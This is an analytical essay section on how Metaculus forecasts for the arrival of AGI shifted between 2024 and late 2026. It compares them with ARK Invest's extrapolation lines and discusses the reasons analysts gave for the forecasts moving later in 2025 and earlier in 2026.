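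ARK's continuing-error line is a bolder prediction than Yudkowsky's because it gives the direction and rough size of the revisions for every later year. Readers can therefore check the predicted revisions against Metaculus users' later forecasts, even before AGI arrives.

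## How the Metaculus forecasts moved afterwards

By late November 2026, the strong question's forecast date was 15 April 2030, a little under two years earlier than the forecast when ARK collected its data. It had already fallen to April 2030 in February 2025, then risen to November 2033 within a year before falling back.

The table compares the years remaining with ARK's two lines, rebuilt from a starting point of 8 years at GPT-4's launch. The first row is the last value on ARK Invest's chart *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), and its date is that of the Metaculus data behind the chart. Most of the other values come from Metaculus' pages, including the one for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which also showed the strong forecast on 30 October 2025. The figures for the start of 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000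 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the figure for 24 December 2025 from Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, and the figure for March 2026 from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| When forecasters gave it | Forecast date | Middle 50% | Years remaining | Well-tuned line | Continuing-error line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About January 2032 | – | 8 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
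| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | 6.5 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| November 2025 | August 2033 | – | 7.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 24 December 2025 | May 2033 | – | 7.4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | – | 7.8 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
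| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Late November 2026 | 15 April 2030 | – | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

### Which line came closer

The well-tuned line came closer than the continuing-error line at each of these dates. Its largest miss was about 2.7 years, in January 2026. The continuing-error line's smallest miss, in late November 2026, was at least as large.

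The result is less clear if the lines start from the date of ARK's data instead of GPT-4's launch. The forecast then takes longer to fall from 50 years to 8, so the continuing-error line is less steep. For late November 2026, the continuing-error line gives 1.8 years and the well-tuned line gives 5.1. Metaculus forecasters said 3.4, so the continuing-error line is closer by about two months. It was also closer in February 2025, when the lines stood at 4.5 and 6.9 years and the forecast at 5.1, but further off at the other eight dates after January 2024. If we measure the misses as ratios, as ARK's logarithmic axis does, the well-tuned line is still slightly closer in November 2026.

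Forecasters moved their date earlier, as ARK's second line assumed, but only by about half as much as even this gentler line required. Most of that movement came in 2026. Between January and late November, the years remaining until the forecast date halved about every eight months, compared with every 1.06 years in ARK's steeper line.

The conclusion a reader drew from the forecasts would have depended on the month they checked. In early 2025 the forecast wait for AGI was about five years, below the well-tuned line, and 80,000 Hours published a graph much like ARK's, with a caption about a fall from 50 years to five. By the end of October the wait was back above seven and a half years. Extending either the fall of early 2025 or the rise that followed would have given a wrong prediction.

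A rough version of Nordhaus's test on the new readings again shows no sign of momentum. From December 2024 on, four of the eight pairs of neighbouring revisions go in the same direction and four in opposite directions. But the readings are unevenly spaced, and several revisions in late 2025 moved the forecast by only a few months. This count could therefore easily miss a slower trend, and the two big swings each lasted most of a year.

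All these scores measure how closely the lines match later forecasts, not how well they predict the arrival of AGI. If forecasters never changed their predicted date, the well-tuned line would match their forecasts perfectly even if that date was decades off.

The later of the two dates from the LessWrong fits, 9 October 2025, also passed without any system resolving the question. Three weeks afterwards, forecasters thought AGI was 7.6 years away.

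### Why the date moved later in 2025

80,000 Hours' analysis, which its host Rob Wiblin recorded in January 2026, starts with OpenAI's o1 and o3. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they made many people in the field expect AGI sooner. People hoped that training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would also make models better at messier work. During 2025 the models got much better at mathematics but still could not reliably book a flight, and it became clear that the training mostly wasn't improving messier work.

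The gains also looked hard to repeat. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, and there were not enough chips to keep multiplying that time. Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the earlier method of predicting the next word. According to a later update to the piece, this figure rests on thin data and could overstate the problem. Wiblin was not very confident in the explanation as a whole, because AI companies had found something new to scale up whenever an earlier approach ran into diminishing returns.

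Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a more specific reason. Its author had thought that AI agents might by then succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, so the author concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely.

These reasons are documented only for the analysts who gave them, though it is reasonable to guess that they also moved the Metaculus forecast. Metaculus users can propose and vote on "key factors", but most of these are events that would change the date if they happened, not explanations of past changes. In the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, a Chinese war with Taiwan had the most votes, 84, followed by strong US regulation of AI companies with 52. The page listed the war as bringing AGI earlier and reliable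 AI agents as making it later, so the labels appear to be reversed.

The passing of time explains only part of the delay. Under the February 2025 forecast, reaching October 2026 without AGI would by itself have moved the median to roughly 2033, but the median was already June 2033 in October 2025. Newcomers may also have contributed, since the number of forecasters grew from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 by the end of October. Nobody has published the newcomers' forecasts separately from those of the older users.

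### Why it moved earlier again in 2026

On the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models were much better at coding and at doing long tasks on their own, and both companies said the models had helped to develop themselves. That month, 80,000 Hours reported that experts were shortening their timelines again, and suggested that the experts were probably overshooting, as they had in the other direction the year before. Between January and mid-March, the Metaculus median moved earlier by 14 months.

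The forecast moved another 22 months earlier by 26 October. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and includes some of the evidence from that period. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in December 2024 when AI would achieve a feat of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054.

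Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. These results support ARK's premise better than anything in the strong question's record, but like those of the 2022 tournament, none of them involve a robot.

In an episode recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) was more cautious, judging the year's evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks. Models still struggled with complicated real-world work, and the best attempts to measure this were odd experiments such as simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager.

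The median most recently fell between 26 October and late November, by nearly seven months. During that time, the AI Futures blog published a post whose title said the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. Metaculus lists the post among the question's key factors, so at least one user thought it relevant, but the timing alone is not enough to show that the post moved the median.

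The 2026 fall came mostly from forecasters giving less weight to late dates, rather than from a growing belief that AGI was imminent. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the late end of the middle 50% moved almost nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036, while the early end moved only about seven months, from October 2028 to March 2028. In October 2026, the steeper continuing-error line implied AGI in July 2027, but forecasters still gave less than a 25% chance to a date that early.

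### How much of the date is about the criteria

80,000 Hours criticises the strong question for requiring general robotic abilities, which makes it too hard because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. It also finds the question too easy, because it doesn't test whether a system can work on its own for a long time or have new scientific ideas. A system could therefore pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

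Others have also worried about the missing tests. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will deserve to be called AGI. They put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, but very few people have traded, and they use play money.

These two faults push the date in opposite directions, so correcting for them is not simple. Other Metaculus forecasts suggest that the robot requirement matters a lot. On one question, forecasters estimate how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. In October 2025 the median was 32.8 months. Adding that to the weak question's median gives July 2030, while the strong question's median was June 2033. Forecasters thus seemed to expect superintelligence about three years before a system that could pass the strong question's tests, which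 would make sense if the software was going to be ready long before the robot. By October 2026 the same calculation gave January 2030, ten months before the strong question's date.

This evidence is rough because adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total. Also, only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question by October 2025, compared with about 1,800 for the strong question, and those 332 may have been people who expected faster progress.

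Wording can also push the forecast later. In November 2025, when the forecast for the strong question was August 2033, the median forecast for "transformative AI" among 164 Metaculus forecasters was February 2044.

The robot requirement probably doesn't explain why the forecasts moved later in 2025, however. The analysts who lengthened their timelines that year were disappointed by how poorly models handled long, messy tasks on a computer, and the strong question doesn't test such tasks. If the same disappointment moved Metaculus users, they were partly forecasting AGI in the usual loose sense rather than as the question defines it.

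### The weak question

The weak question does not require a robot, so it offers a partial check. In spring 2023, The Decoder reported the weak question's median as January 2026. Later forecasts come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and from the pages that also gave the strong forecast.

| When forecasters gave it | Forecast date | Middle 50% | Years remaining |
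|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | 2.7 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1.8 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1.7 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 2.0 |
| November 2025 | 19 November 2027 | – | 2.0 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 0.9 |

The weak question's date slipped by seven months between August and November 2025, and the strong question's forecast was also later than at the start of the year, which is another reason to doubt that robotics caused the delay. Over the following year, the weak median moved only about two and a half months earlier, while the strong median moved almost three years earlier. The gap between them shrank from nearly six years to just over three.

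Just after GPT-4's launch, the median forecast for the weak question was January 2026. The question was still open in late October 2026, so that median seems to have been too early, contrary to ARK's premise. One missed median is weak evidence, since forecasters had given even odds that the date would be later.

It is also possible that a qualifying system already exists. On 26 October 2026, a quarter of the forecast's probability was on dates before 23 September, more than a month earlier. Some of this may come from users who had not updated their forecasts. Others may have expected a later ruling that an existing model had met the criteria, which is plausible because the question relies on a discontinued contest for its Turing test. The strong question has not resolved either.
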